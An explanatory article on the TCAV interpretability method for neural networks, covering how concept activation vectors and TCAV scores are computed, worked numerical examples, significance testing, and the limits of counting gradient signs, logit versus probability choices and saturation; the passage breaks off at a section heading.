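# What the TCAV score measures

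## How the TCAV score is computed

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for examining a trained neural network in terms of concepts that people can name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and much of the later research on concept-based explanation builds on it. The usual example is a network that classifies photographs and labels some of them "zebra". Someone who wants to know whether stripes are relevant to that label can supply a few dozen pictures of striped things and compute a TCAV score, a number between 0 and 1, for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra".

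Many explanation methods of the time explained a network's output in terms of its raw input. A saliency map, for instance, weights each pixel of a picture by how strongly the output depends on it. Kim and colleagues objected that people do not think in pixels. They wanted a method that would work on an existing network without retraining and accept any concept a user could illustrate with examples, even one absent from the network's training labels. They tried it on two well-known image classifiers and on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

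The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which a tiny step in the direction of the concept raises the network's output for that class. Much of the later dispute about what the score means comes from details of this definition.

### A network in two parts

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes the new list on. The last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function can then turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but the TCAV score is defined using the logits.

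The analyst first chooses a layer $l$, which divides the network into two parts. The lower part, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ (a photograph, say) into the list of numbers that the layer produces, called its activations. In many image networks, a layer's output is a block with a width, a height and a number of channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long list. The upper part turns the activations into logits, and $h_{l,k}$ is the part of it that computes the logit of class $k$. The network itself is unchanged, but writing its computation as two steps lets the analyst ask how the logit would change if the activations were slightly different.

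A gradient answers that question for very small differences. Suppose we raise a photograph's first activation by a tiny amount and hold all the others fixed. The resulting change in the zebra logit, divided by the change in the activation, is a slope. The gradient of the logit at that photograph is the list of these slopes, one for each activation. If the zebra logit were 3 times the first activation plus 2 times the second, the gradient would be (3, 2) for every photograph. But networks usually have more nonlinear layers above the cut, so the slopes depend on the activations, and each photograph has its own gradient.

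### From example pictures to a direction

Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. The analyst gathers one set of inputs that show the concept and a second set to compare them with. For "striped", the concept examples might be photographs of striped objects, and the comparison examples are usually random photographs. The sets can be small. In one test of whether arms matter to the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each concept from an image search engine.

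The comparison examples may also come from rival concepts. To measure stripes rather than texture in general, Kim and colleagues compared striped pictures with a pool of dotted and meshed ones, and they used such relative comparisons in many of their experiments. The choice of comparison examples affects what the score means because the direction from dots towards stripes may differ from the direction from random pictures towards stripes.

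The analyst runs both sets through the lower part of the network and trains a linear classifier on the activations. For an input with activations $a$, the classifier computes $v \cdot a + b$, which means it multiplies each activation by the matching weight in $v$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. If the total is above zero, it labels the input "concept", and otherwise "comparison". The boundary between the two labels is where $v \cdot a + b = 0$. This is a line with two activations, a plane with three and a hyperplane with more.

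The weight vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary, because $v \cdot a$ has the same value at every point $a$ on the boundary. It points towards the side where the concept examples lie, and is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. Moving an input's activations along the CAV takes them directly towards the side the classifier labels as the concept.

Several kinds of linear classifier can be used. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, and that the official code also offers logistic regression. A simpler method, which needs no training, is to subtract the average activations of the comparison examples from the average activations of the concept examples. Whatever the method, the separation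 is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers are typically 80 to 95% accurate.

### Sensitivity and score

Now the two halves meet. The gradient holds the slopes of the zebra logit at one photograph, and the CAV is a direction in the same space of activations. The slope of the logit in the direction of the CAV, called the directional derivative, is the photograph's conceptual sensitivity. For concept $C$, class $k$ and layer $l$,

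$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v .$$

The middle expression is the definition. It gives the change in the logit after a step of length $\epsilon$ along the CAV, divided by $\epsilon$, as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. In practice, one computes it using the expression on the right, where $\nabla$ is the gradient, by multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and summing. A positive result means that a tiny step towards the concept raises the logit. This happens when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees.

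Kim and colleagues take the CAV to have length one. This choice doesn't affect the final score, because a longer CAV would multiply every sensitivity by the same positive number without changing any signs.

That final score is a count. Let $X_k$ be the inputs that carry the label $k$, for example a collection of zebra photographs. Then

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in } X_k} .$$

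In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) rewrite the TCAV score as an average over the zebra photographs, where each photograph counts as 1 if its conceptual sensitivity is above zero and 0 if it is not.

According to PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, the documentation of a code library that includes TCAV, the official TCAV code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss instead of the logit. This loss falls as the probability of the class rises, but the probability can fall even when the logit rises. Suppose a network has only the classes "zebra" and "horse", and a step along the CAV raises the horse logit three times as much as it raises the zebra logit. The logit rule counts the photograph as positive for "zebra" because the zebra logit rises. But the softmax depends on the difference between the logits, so the probability of "zebra" falls and the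 code counts the same photograph as negative.

### Five zebras by hand

Real layers can have many thousands of activations, but suppose this one has two, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Two striped pictures have the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two random pictures have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The striped pictures average (4, 5) and the random ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the random average from the striped average gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a CAV of length one.

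Suppose the upper part of the network computes the zebra logit as $10 + a_1 a_2 - a_2^2$. The slopes in $a_1$ and $a_2$ give the gradient $(a_2,\ a_1 - 2a_2)$, which varies from one photograph to the next. Here are five zebra photographs.

| Zebra | Activations | Zebra logit | Gradient | Conceptual sensitivity | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 14 | (1, 3) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 | 1 |
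| B | (5, 2) | 16 | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | 1 |
| C | (5, 3) | 16 | (3, −1) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 | 1 |
| D | (4, 3) | 13 | (3, −2) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 |
| E | (2, 4) | 2 | (4, −6) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.4 | 0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are above zero, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8.

One can check the slope for zebra A without calculus. A step of 0.01 along the CAV moves its activations from (5, 1) to (5.006, 1.008). The logit rises from 14 to about 14.03, which gives a slope of 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. The same step from zebra E lowers the logit from 2 to about 1.976.

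The score in this example depends on the logit's formula being curved. If the upper part were affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), such as $3a_1 + 2a_2$, every zebra would have the gradient (3, 2) and a sensitivity of 3.4, so the score would be exactly 1. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, an affine upper part gives every input a sensitivity of the same sign, so the score from a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. They add that the upper part is usually affine at the average-pooling layer near the end of common image networks such as ResNet and Inception.

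### Many runs and a significance test

A linear classifier will return a boundary for any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so a CAV always exists, whether or not it relates to the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues considered this a pitfall of the method and proposed a significance test to guard against it.

The analyst keeps the concept examples and trains the CAV again and again, each time with different comparison examples. Each CAV yields its own TCAV score. In the example above, suppose that a new batch of random pictures has the average activations (4, 1). The difference from the striped average is now (0, 4), and the new CAV is (0, 1). Each zebra's sensitivity is then just the second entry of its gradient: 3, 1, −1, −2 and −6. Two of these are above zero, and the score drops to 2/5. The average over the two runs is 0.6. In general, with $s$ runs and scores $T_1, \dots,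 T_s$, the multi-run score is

$$T_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{j=1}^{s} T_j .$$

Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs. On the resulting scores they ran a two-sided t-test of the hypothesis that the true score is 0.5. The t-test compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the distance that the scatter of the runs would lead one to expect:

$$t = \frac{T_{\text{multi}} - 0.5}{\text{standard deviation of the scores} \,/\, \sqrt{s}} .$$

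The test is two-sided, so scores well below 0.5 count as evidence just as scores well above it do. The p-value, computed from $t$, is the probability of a result at least this far from 0.5 if the hypothesis were true. The concept passes if the p-value is below a threshold $\alpha$. Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter by dividing $\alpha$ by $m$, the number of hypotheses, which they set to 2.

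Suppose ten runs have an average score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Then $t$ is about 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.03. The concept would pass at the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it fails at the corrected threshold of 0.025.

In the 2017 experiments, Kim and colleagues left out CAVs that failed the significance test. They excluded the concept "dotted" at one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, for example, even though it had a high score for the class "zebra". Later users have often used fewer runs. Aslam and colleagues train 30 CAVs for each concept and use a threshold of 0.05, and a textbook chapter by Li gives an example with ten random sets of 50 images each and no Bonferroni correction.

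Descriptions of the test also differ. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) compares a concept's scores with those of random concepts, whose "concept examples" are random pictures, instead of with the fixed value of 0.5. The two baselines are related. If a direction gives a positive sensitivity, the opposite direction gives a negative one, so scores from directions picked at random average 0.5, ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero. A single random direction can still score far from 0.5, which is one reason the test's reliability depends on how scores vary between runs.

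### Reading the number

On the usual reading, given by Wenkmann and Garreau, a score close to 1 means that the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a score close to 0 means that it pushes against the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Schnoor and colleagues similarly describe predominantly positive, negative and neutral influence. On this reading, the 0.8 in the example would count as fairly strong support for stripes. Li takes such a score to mean that the concept "striped" positively influenced 80% of the "zebra" predictions. Kim's own explanation, in a 2018 talk excerpted in Domino's *Model interpretability with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors)*, is closer to the formula and describes the score as how many out of a hundred zebra pictures returned a positive directional derivative.

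Zebra D, with a sensitivity of 0.2, counts as much toward the score as zebra A, with 3.0, because the score depends only on the sign of the conceptual sensitivity. Kim and colleagues point this out and note that one could instead use a measure that takes magnitude into account. Others have since done so. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, reports a magnitude score alongside the sign count, and *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses the raw directional derivative.

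Kim and colleagues say that the count makes conceptual sensitivities easy to interpret across all inputs with a given label, and one of their goals for the method was a single measure for a whole class. They contrasted this with saliency maps, each of which explains one picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, a person who wants to know how much ears matter to the class "cat" has to inspect many maps and form an overall impression. Explanations of single inputs may also contradict each other within a class, which Kim and colleagues thought would make users trust the method less. A fraction of the class avoids both problems, and nobody has to decide how to weigh a large sensitivity in one photograph against a small one in another.

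A concept is *encoded* at a layer if one can read it off the activations, whether or not it affects the output. The usual evidence is the linear classifier's accuracy on examples it has not seen. A model is *sensitive* to a concept at an input if a tiny step along the CAV changes the logit, which is what the directional derivative measures. A model *uses* a concept if the concept's presence or absence in real inputs changes the model's output. People often take the TCAV score as a measure of use. Schnoor and colleagues judge whether a concept is encoded by the CAV's accuracy, and whether it is used by the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues present their code package as a way to understand what signals a network uses for prediction, and in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim answered "Yes" when asked whether TCAV reveals which concepts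 a model is using to make its decisions. A later review by Yeh and colleagues, which Kim co-authored, is more cautious and says that TCAV scores only determine whether a concept is "related" to the prediction. Showing that the model uses the concept takes a further argument, because removing a zebra's stripes changes the activations much more than an infinitesimal step along the CAV does, and possibly in a different direction.

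## What a count of signs keeps and what it discards

Suppose an analyst tests two concepts on the same 100 zebra photographs. Concept A has a conceptual sensitivity of +0.01 on every photograph. Concept B has a sensitivity of +5 on 60 photographs and −0.1 on the other 40. Concept A gets a TCAV score of 1.00 and concept B gets 0.60. But the mean sensitivity is 0.01 for A and (60 × 5 − 40 × 0.1) / 100 = 2.96 for B, almost 300 times as large.

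In the five-zebra example, the average striped picture lay 5 units from the average random picture. If the slopes stayed the same over that distance (and they may well not), moving a photograph 5 units along concept A would raise its zebra logit by 0.05. With the other logits fixed, this would raise the odds of "zebra" by about 5%. The same move along concept B would raise the logit by 25 for 60 of the photographs, enough for the model to label almost any photograph "zebra", and lower it by 0.5 for the rest.

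The score does not reflect this difference. It stays the same if each photograph's sensitivity is multiplied by a positive number, even a different one for each photograph. Nor does the score determine the sign of the mean sensitivity. For example, a concept with a sensitivity of +0.1 on 90 photographs and −5 on the other 10 has a score of 0.90 and a mean of −0.41. A score above 0.5 does guarantee a positive median, because more than half of the photographs have positive sensitivities.

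Kim and colleagues introduce the score as a measure of the "relative importance" of each concept to a class. That description fits only if importance means pushing many inputs the same way, however weakly. Schnoor and colleagues describe the score more carefully, as a measure of the "prevalence of positive directional derivatives".

### Zero counts as negative

Schnoor and colleagues point out that an input on which the concept has no effect counts the same as one on which the concept lowers the logit. A concept with a sensitivity of exactly zero on all 100 photographs would therefore have a score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit on all of them.

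Exact zeros can come from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many networks have between their layers. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If, for some photograph, a step along the CAV can affect the logit only through ReLUs whose inputs are all clearly negative, a tiny step leaves their outputs at zero and the logit doesn't change. This is unlikely in a wide layer of a large network, where a CAV usually has some weight on thousands of activations, but it is more likely in a small network.

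Computing the score again with the CAV reversed reveals whether any sensitivities are zero. Reversing the CAV swaps positive and negative sensitivities but leaves zeros unchanged, so the two scores add up to 1 minus the fraction of zeros. Suppose a concept has a sensitivity of +1 on 30 photographs, −1 on 10 and 0 on 60. Its score is 0.30, which could be mistaken for evidence that the concept counts against the class, although three times as many photographs have positive sensitivities as negative ones. The reversed CAV gives a score of 0.10, so the two scores add up to 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 is the fraction of photographs with zero sensitivity.

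This matters to anyone who takes a score of 0.5 to mean that a concept is irrelevant. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a study of different ways to compute CAVs, assumes that an insensitive model has an expected score of 0.5 and reports the distance |TCAV − 0.5|. That works when the sensitivities scatter evenly around zero. But if they were all exactly zero, the score would be 0 and the distance would be 0.5, its maximum. Schnoor and colleagues use a smoothed version of the score that counts an input as one half if its whole gradient is zero. Counting every zero sensitivity as one half would raise the score in the example from 0.30 to 0.60.

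### Affine layers and the necktie experiment

The result that Aslam and colleagues prove about affine upper parts takes one line. If the logit is $h_{l,k}(a) = w \cdot a + b$, a step of length $\epsilon$ along the CAV gives the slope

$$\frac{[\,w \cdot (a + \epsilon v) + b\,] - [\,w \cdot a + b\,]}{\epsilon} = w \cdot v .$$

The activations $a$ cancel out, so every input has the same sensitivity, $w \cdot v$. The score is 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise.

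The photographs therefore don't affect the result. Replacing the zebras with pictures of trucks, or with noise, would leave the score for the zebra logit unchanged. Aslam and colleagues use this to save computing time, since one dot product replaces a gradient calculation for every input. But a score of 1 at such a layer doesn't indicate a strong effect. It means only that the angle between $w$ and $v$ is less than 90 degrees, so an angle of 89 degrees gives the same score as an angle of 10.

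A random direction passes this test half the time. In the 2048-dimensional activation space of ResNet-50's average-pooling layer, a random direction is typically within a degree or two of being perpendicular to $w$, but it still scores 0 or 1.

An experiment by Aslam and colleagues shows the pattern. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which about 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie. A network might therefore learn to treat a necktie as evidence for "non-blond". To test this, they trained 30 CAVs per layer, using pictures of people with neckties as concept examples and people without them as comparison examples. At the average-pooling layer of all three networks, every CAV gave "necktie" a score of 1 for the class "non-blond".

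One step earlier in the Inception network, the CAVs from support vector machines had a mean score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. This layer, Mixed_7c, is the final convolutional block in the published code for *inception v3*. Only average pooling and a weighted sum come after it when the network is in use, and pooling is itself a weighted sum, so the theorem applies here too. Each of the 30 scores has to be 0 or 1. Sixteen ones and fourteen zeros have a mean of 16/30 = 0.533, and their standard deviation is

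$$\sqrt{\frac{16 \times (1 - 0.533)^2 + 14 \times (0 - 0.533)^2}{29}} = 0.507 .$$

For scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean, the standard deviation is largest when every score is 0 or 1. For 30 scores with a mean of 0.533, that maximum is 0.507, so every score here must be 0 or 1, apart from a tiny departure that rounding would allow.

ResNet's last block has the same structure, and its mean of 0.967 and standard deviation of 0.183 match what 29 ones and a single zero would give. At DenseNet's last dense layer, however, the mean was 0.452 and the standard deviation 0.340, well below the 0.506 that all-or-nothing scores would give, so some CAVs must have had intermediate scores. Such scores are possible because the standard DenseNet has another ReLU between that layer and the final weighted sum, so its upper part is not affine.

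A multi-run score near 0.5 can arise in two ways. Each CAV may split the photographs about evenly, in which case the concept raises the class score for some photographs and lowers it for others. Or each CAV may give all the photographs the same sign, with the sign varying from one CAV to another. Inception's 0.533 arose in the second way, so it reflects the instability of the CAVs more than how the network treats different faces, although the usual reading would be that neckties have no consistent effect on the class. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, so it's worth reporting along with the mean.

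The significance test does not measure the size of the effect either. Thirty scores of 1 have no spread, so they pass the test at any threshold, even if $w \cdot v$ is 0.01 each time. Passing shows that the sign is reproducible. Anyone who wants the size of the effect at an affine layer can report $w \cdot v$, which they have to compute anyway.

### The logit can rise while the probability falls

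So far the sensitivities have been slopes of the logit. To see when the probability moves the other way, write the logits as $z_1, z_2, \dots$. The logarithm of the softmax probability of class $k$ is

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

Write $S_j$ for the slope of logit $j$ along the CAV. The first term on the right has the slope $S_k$. In the second term, each $e^{z_j}$ grows at the rate $e^{z_j} S_j$, and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials turns this into $p_j S_j$. The slope of the log-probability is therefore

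$$S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j ,$$

the sensitivity of the class minus the average sensitivity of all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A concept makes "zebra" more probable only if it raises the zebra logit by more than this average.

Suppose that in the earlier case, where the horse logit rises three times as fast as the zebra logit, the sensitivities are +1 for zebra and +3 for horse, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average of the sensitivities is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the slope of the log-probability of "zebra" is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A step of 0.01 along the CAV lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.6 to about 0.595.

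The count is the same whether one uses the probability or its logarithm. The slope of $p_k$ is $p_k$ times the slope of $\log p_k$, and $p_k$ is positive, so the two slopes have the same sign. The cross-entropy loss for an input labelled $k$ is $-\log p_k$, so counting the inputs for which the loss falls also gives the same score.

In the extreme case, a step along the CAV raises every logit equally. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that the logit's slope can then be arbitrarily large while the probability's slope is zero. If this happened on every zebra photograph, the TCAV score would be 1 when computed from logits and 0 when computed from probabilities, because a slope of zero doesn't count as positive.

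The choice of output also limits the affine theorem. With only two classes, the slope of the log-probability simplifies to $(1 - p_k)(S_k - S_{\text{other}})$. At an affine layer the second factor is the same for every input, so the sign is too, and the score is still 0 or 1. With three or more classes, the sign can vary between inputs. Suppose the sensitivities are +1 for zebra, +3 for horse and −2 for truck on every photograph. A photograph with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a slope of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, whereas one with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has a slope of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. The score at the same layer can therefore be between 0 and 1 if one differentiates the probability instead of the logit.

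Single logits have a more basic problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input, whatever it is, to all the logits leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged, but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of the added function. They conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

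The five zebras had sensitivities of 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 and −2.4, which gave a TCAV score of 0.8. If we add $-4 \times (0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2)$ to every logit in the network, the sensitivities drop to −1.0, −2.0, −3.0, −3.8 and −6.4, because this function has a slope of −4 along the CAV, and the score becomes 0. Adding $3 \times (0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2)$ instead makes all five sensitivities positive, and the score becomes 1. The original network and both modified ones assign exactly the same probabilities to every photograph.

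*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates such an alteration on an image classifier, using activations from a pooling layer multiplied by a constant. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The paper also notes that the original and altered networks are at the same minimum of the training loss, so ordinary training doesn't favor either.

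None of this shows that trained networks contain a large common term of this kind. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look so informative in practice if they could be anything. They hypothesize that the logits also form an implicit model of what the inputs of each class look like. When they trained image classifiers so that this implicit model matched the data better, the gradients became more useful as explanations, and when they made the match worse, the gradients became less useful. They studied gradients with respect to pixels. If the same holds for a layer's activations, a positive logit sensitivity might mean that a step towards stripes makes the activations more typical of a zebra, which is different from making the network favour "zebra" over "horse".

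The probability is therefore the better choice for questions about classification. Lerma and Lucas also generally favour it, except for methods that suffer when gradients vanish. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the slope of the probability is close to zero, which is a problem for methods that rely on the size of the slope. A count of signs largely avoids this problem, because a sensitivity of 0.000001 counts as much as a larger one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Analysts who want to compare two classes can also differentiate the zebra logit minus the horse logit. Any function common to both logits cancels out of the difference.

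### What the software differentiates

A PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes the function that the original TCAV code uses to determine the sign of a sensitivity. According to a comment in the code, the gradient points in the direction that decreases the probability of the class, so the function counts an input when the product of gradient and CAV is below zero. This inequality is also strict, so a product of zero counts against the concept. PyTorch Concepts uses the logit by default, so reproducing this behaviour there requires supplying minus the loss as the output to differentiate.

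By default, Captum takes the gradient of whatever output the user's model returns for the target class, which is a logit in some models and a softmax probability in others. Two people could therefore get different scores for the same trained network using the same pictures and CAV. The documentation of Xplique, a similar library for TensorFlow, mentions only "the gradient of the label", which could mean either.

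Adapting the code for a new model can introduce another variation. Gareth001's *InceptionV3 keras v2.2.4 public image model wrapper for TCAV* adapts the original code to a two-class image model and passes the softmax output to a loss function that applies softmax again. With two classes, the second softmax changes the size of the slopes but none of their signs, so the TCAV score stays the same. With three or more classes, it can also change signs. Because the name TCAV doesn't specify which output is differentiated, a published score is hard to interpret without that information.

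### Measures that keep the size

Averaging the sensitivities instead of counting their signs would separate concepts A and B, but a few extreme inputs can skew a mean. A concept with a sensitivity of −0.1 on 99 photographs and +20 on one has a mean sensitivity of about 0.10 and a TCAV score of 0.01. Large positive and negative sensitivities can also cancel, so a concept with strong but opposite effects on two kinds of zebra looks irrelevant.

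A mean also has units, logits per unit of activation. Suppose an engineer multiplies all the activations of a layer by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. The network computes exactly what it did before, and the CAV still points the same way. The TCAV score doesn't change either, but every sensitivity is a tenth of its former size. This makes it hard to compare means between layers or networks.

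Captum's documentation and code disagree about what its "magnitude" option computes. The documentation inside the code defines it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, but the code computes the plain mean. In the sample output, the two magnitude values for each pair of concepts add up to 1. The documented formula would give that sum for two opposite directions, whereas the means would add up to 0. The code also doesn't scale the linear classifier's weights to length one. Doubling the weights would double the mean, so the number partly depends on the classifier's training.

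The documented formula, which could be called the positive share, is a reasonable measure in its own right. It has no units, and inputs with zero sensitivity don't affect it. But it only compares the positive sensitivities with the negative ones, so Concept A, whose sensitivities are tiny and all positive, still gets the highest possible value.

*CEBaB* uses a different compromise. It passes each raw sensitivity through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. It does this because its benchmark compares explanations with changes in a model's probabilities, which always lie in that range. Small values hardly change (0.01 remains about 0.01), while 5 becomes 0.9999, so outliers have less influence. However, the results are still not changes in probability, and how strongly tanh compresses the sensitivities depends on the layer's arbitrary units.

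The following table shows these measures for the examples. Concept C has the outlier, and concept D has the zeros. The last column is the average of the squeezed sensitivities over the 100 inputs.

| Concept | Sensitivities on 100 inputs | TCAV score | Mean | Positive share | Mean of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 on all | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | +5 on 60, −0.1 on 40 | 0.60 | 2.96 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
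| C | −0.1 on 99, +20 on 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| D | +1 on 30, −1 on 10, 0 on 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Concept C best shows the advantage of counting signs. In a set of 100 photographs, one photograph can change the TCAV score by at most 0.01, whatever its sensitivity, but it can change the mean by any amount. Gradients in deep networks can vary greatly in size between inputs, and an analyst often can't tell whether an extreme value reflects something important or an accident of the network's shape at that point. Counting signs is a sensible way to find out whether a concept pushes most of a class in one direction.

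This robustness fails near zero, where a change from +0.001 to −0.001 removes an example from the count of positives. Smoothed scores, such as the one Schnoor and colleagues propose, reduce that jump by counting a sensitivity near zero as about half a positive one.

The score and the mean fail in different cases, so it makes sense to report both, along with a few percentiles of the sensitivities. The percentiles would show that concept B has two groups of photographs and that concept C has one strange photograph. Multiplying the mean by the distance along the CAV between the average concept example and the average comparison example partly solves the problem of units. The result is in logits, and multiplying all the activations by 10 no longer changes it. For concept B, with a distance of 5, the result would be 14.8 logits. But this calculation assumes that the slope at one point holds all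 the way from a plain picture to a striped one. Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path, avoid that assumption but require choosing a starting point.

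## What a gradient at one point says about larger changes

Multiplying a sensitivity by the distance from plain pictures to striped ones gives the effect in logits only if the slope is constant over that distance. Reading a high TCAV score as evidence that a zebra's stripes matter to the network requires the weaker assumption that the slope keeps the same sign.

This is easily confused with the assumption that a concept has a single direction. A CAV is one straight direction, so it can represent stripes only if adding stripes moves the activations of different photographs in roughly the same direction. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two assumptions. Whether a concept has a single direction depends on the layers below the cut, while the output's response to a step in that direction depends on the layers above it.

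Some methods don't use a single direction for each concept. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes one called Concept Gradients, which trains a separate concept predictor that need not be linear, so the concept's direction can differ from one input to the next. But the method still relies on gradients at one point. The discussion below therefore assumes that the single straight direction is right and considers only the response along it.

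### Two small examples

Let $t$ be the amount of a concept in an input, measured along the CAV, and suppose the class logit is $4\min(t, 1)$. The logit rises from 0 to 4 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 4. At $t = 2$ the gradient is 0, but removing the concept, which takes $t$ from 2 to 0, lowers the logit by 4. This is called saturation, because the input already has so much of the concept that adding a little more doesn't change the logit. If 90% of the inputs in a class lie beyond $t = 1$ and the rest lie between 0 and 1, the TCAV score is 0.1, because slopes of zero don't count as positive. A score this low is usually read to mean that the concept counts against the class, even though removing the concept would lower the logit of every input in the class.

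Now suppose the logit is $t - t^2$. The slope is $1 - 2t$, which at $t = 0.4$ is +0.2. A step of 1 takes the logit from 0.24 to $1.4 - 1.96 = -0.56$, a drop of 0.8. The slope gives the right sign only for increases in $t$ smaller than 0.2. Removing the concept, by setting $t = 0$, also lowers the logit, by 0.24. Whether the concept "helps" this input therefore depends on whether we compare the input with a version that has less of the concept or one that has much more.

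The five zebras from the worked example behave like this too. Their logit was $10 + a_1 a_2 - a_2^2$ and the CAV was (0.6, 0.8). A step of length $s$ along the CAV changes the logit of a zebra with sensitivity $S$ by $S s - 0.16 s^2$. A step of 5 is the distance between the average random picture and the average striped one.

| Zebra | Sensitivity | Change after +5 | Change after +10 | Change after −5 |
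|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +11 | +14 | −19 |
| B | 2.0 | +6 | +4 | −14 |
| C | 1.0 | +1 | −6 | −9 |
| D | 0.2 | −3 | −14 | −5 |
| E | −2.4 | −16 | −40 | +8 |

The share of zebras whose logit rises is 0.8 for a tiny step, 0.6 for a step of 5 and 0.4 for a step of 10. Zebra D loses 3 points if its stripes increase by the full distance and 5 points if they decrease by the same amount.

### Saturation inside a network

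Logits come before the softmax, so using them avoids its saturation near a probability of 1 but leaves out the other classes. The layers between the cut and the logits can also saturate. A single ReLU can cause this, since $4\min(t,1)$ equals $4 - 4\,\text{ReLU}(1 - t)$. At $t = 2$, the ReLU's input is −1 and its output is zero, so small changes in $t$ have no effect.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) looked for saturation in the Inception image classifier by scaling photographs from black up to full intensity. For most images, the output had flattened by 20% of full intensity, and the outputs of intermediate layers flattened too. The paper hypothesizes that gradients flatten once the network has learned a feature well, because its inputs then lie far from the decision boundary. If so, the concepts a network relies on most are also the most likely to have a misleadingly small slope.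 But the experiment dimmed the whole picture at once, so it doesn't establish how often a single concept saturates.

Transformers also use softmaxes in attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the underlying score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or about 7 for a weight of 0.001. Much smaller changes hardly move the weight, so a gradient gives little indication of what a larger step would do.

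### Straight pieces

In a ReLU network, everything above the cut is affine as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Activation space therefore consists of many regions, each with its own constant gradient. The conceptual sensitivity exactly predicts the effect of a step of any length that stays within one region.

The regions are small, though. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) computes the distance to the nearest border by dividing each neuron's distance from its switching point by the length of that neuron's gradient and taking the smallest result. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, in randomly initialized networks, this distance is on average inversely proportional to the number of neurons, while the number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of neurons. These results concern a network's inputs, but the part above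 the cut is itself a network whose inputs are the activations. If that part is large, a step from plain to striped will usually cross many borders.

Crossing one boundary may not matter, since it switches only one ReLU among thousands. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activations to another's in language models. Hundreds or thousands of gates (which play a role like that of ReLUs) changed sign along the way, but the output typically changed sharply at only one border and barely changed elsewhere. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls these flat areas activation plateaus and notes that they occur around activations from ordinary inputs, which tolerate small perturbations. TCAV would still count the sign of the slope on a plateau, but there is no particular reason for that sign to match the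 direction of the jump at the edge.

### How well gradients predict real steps

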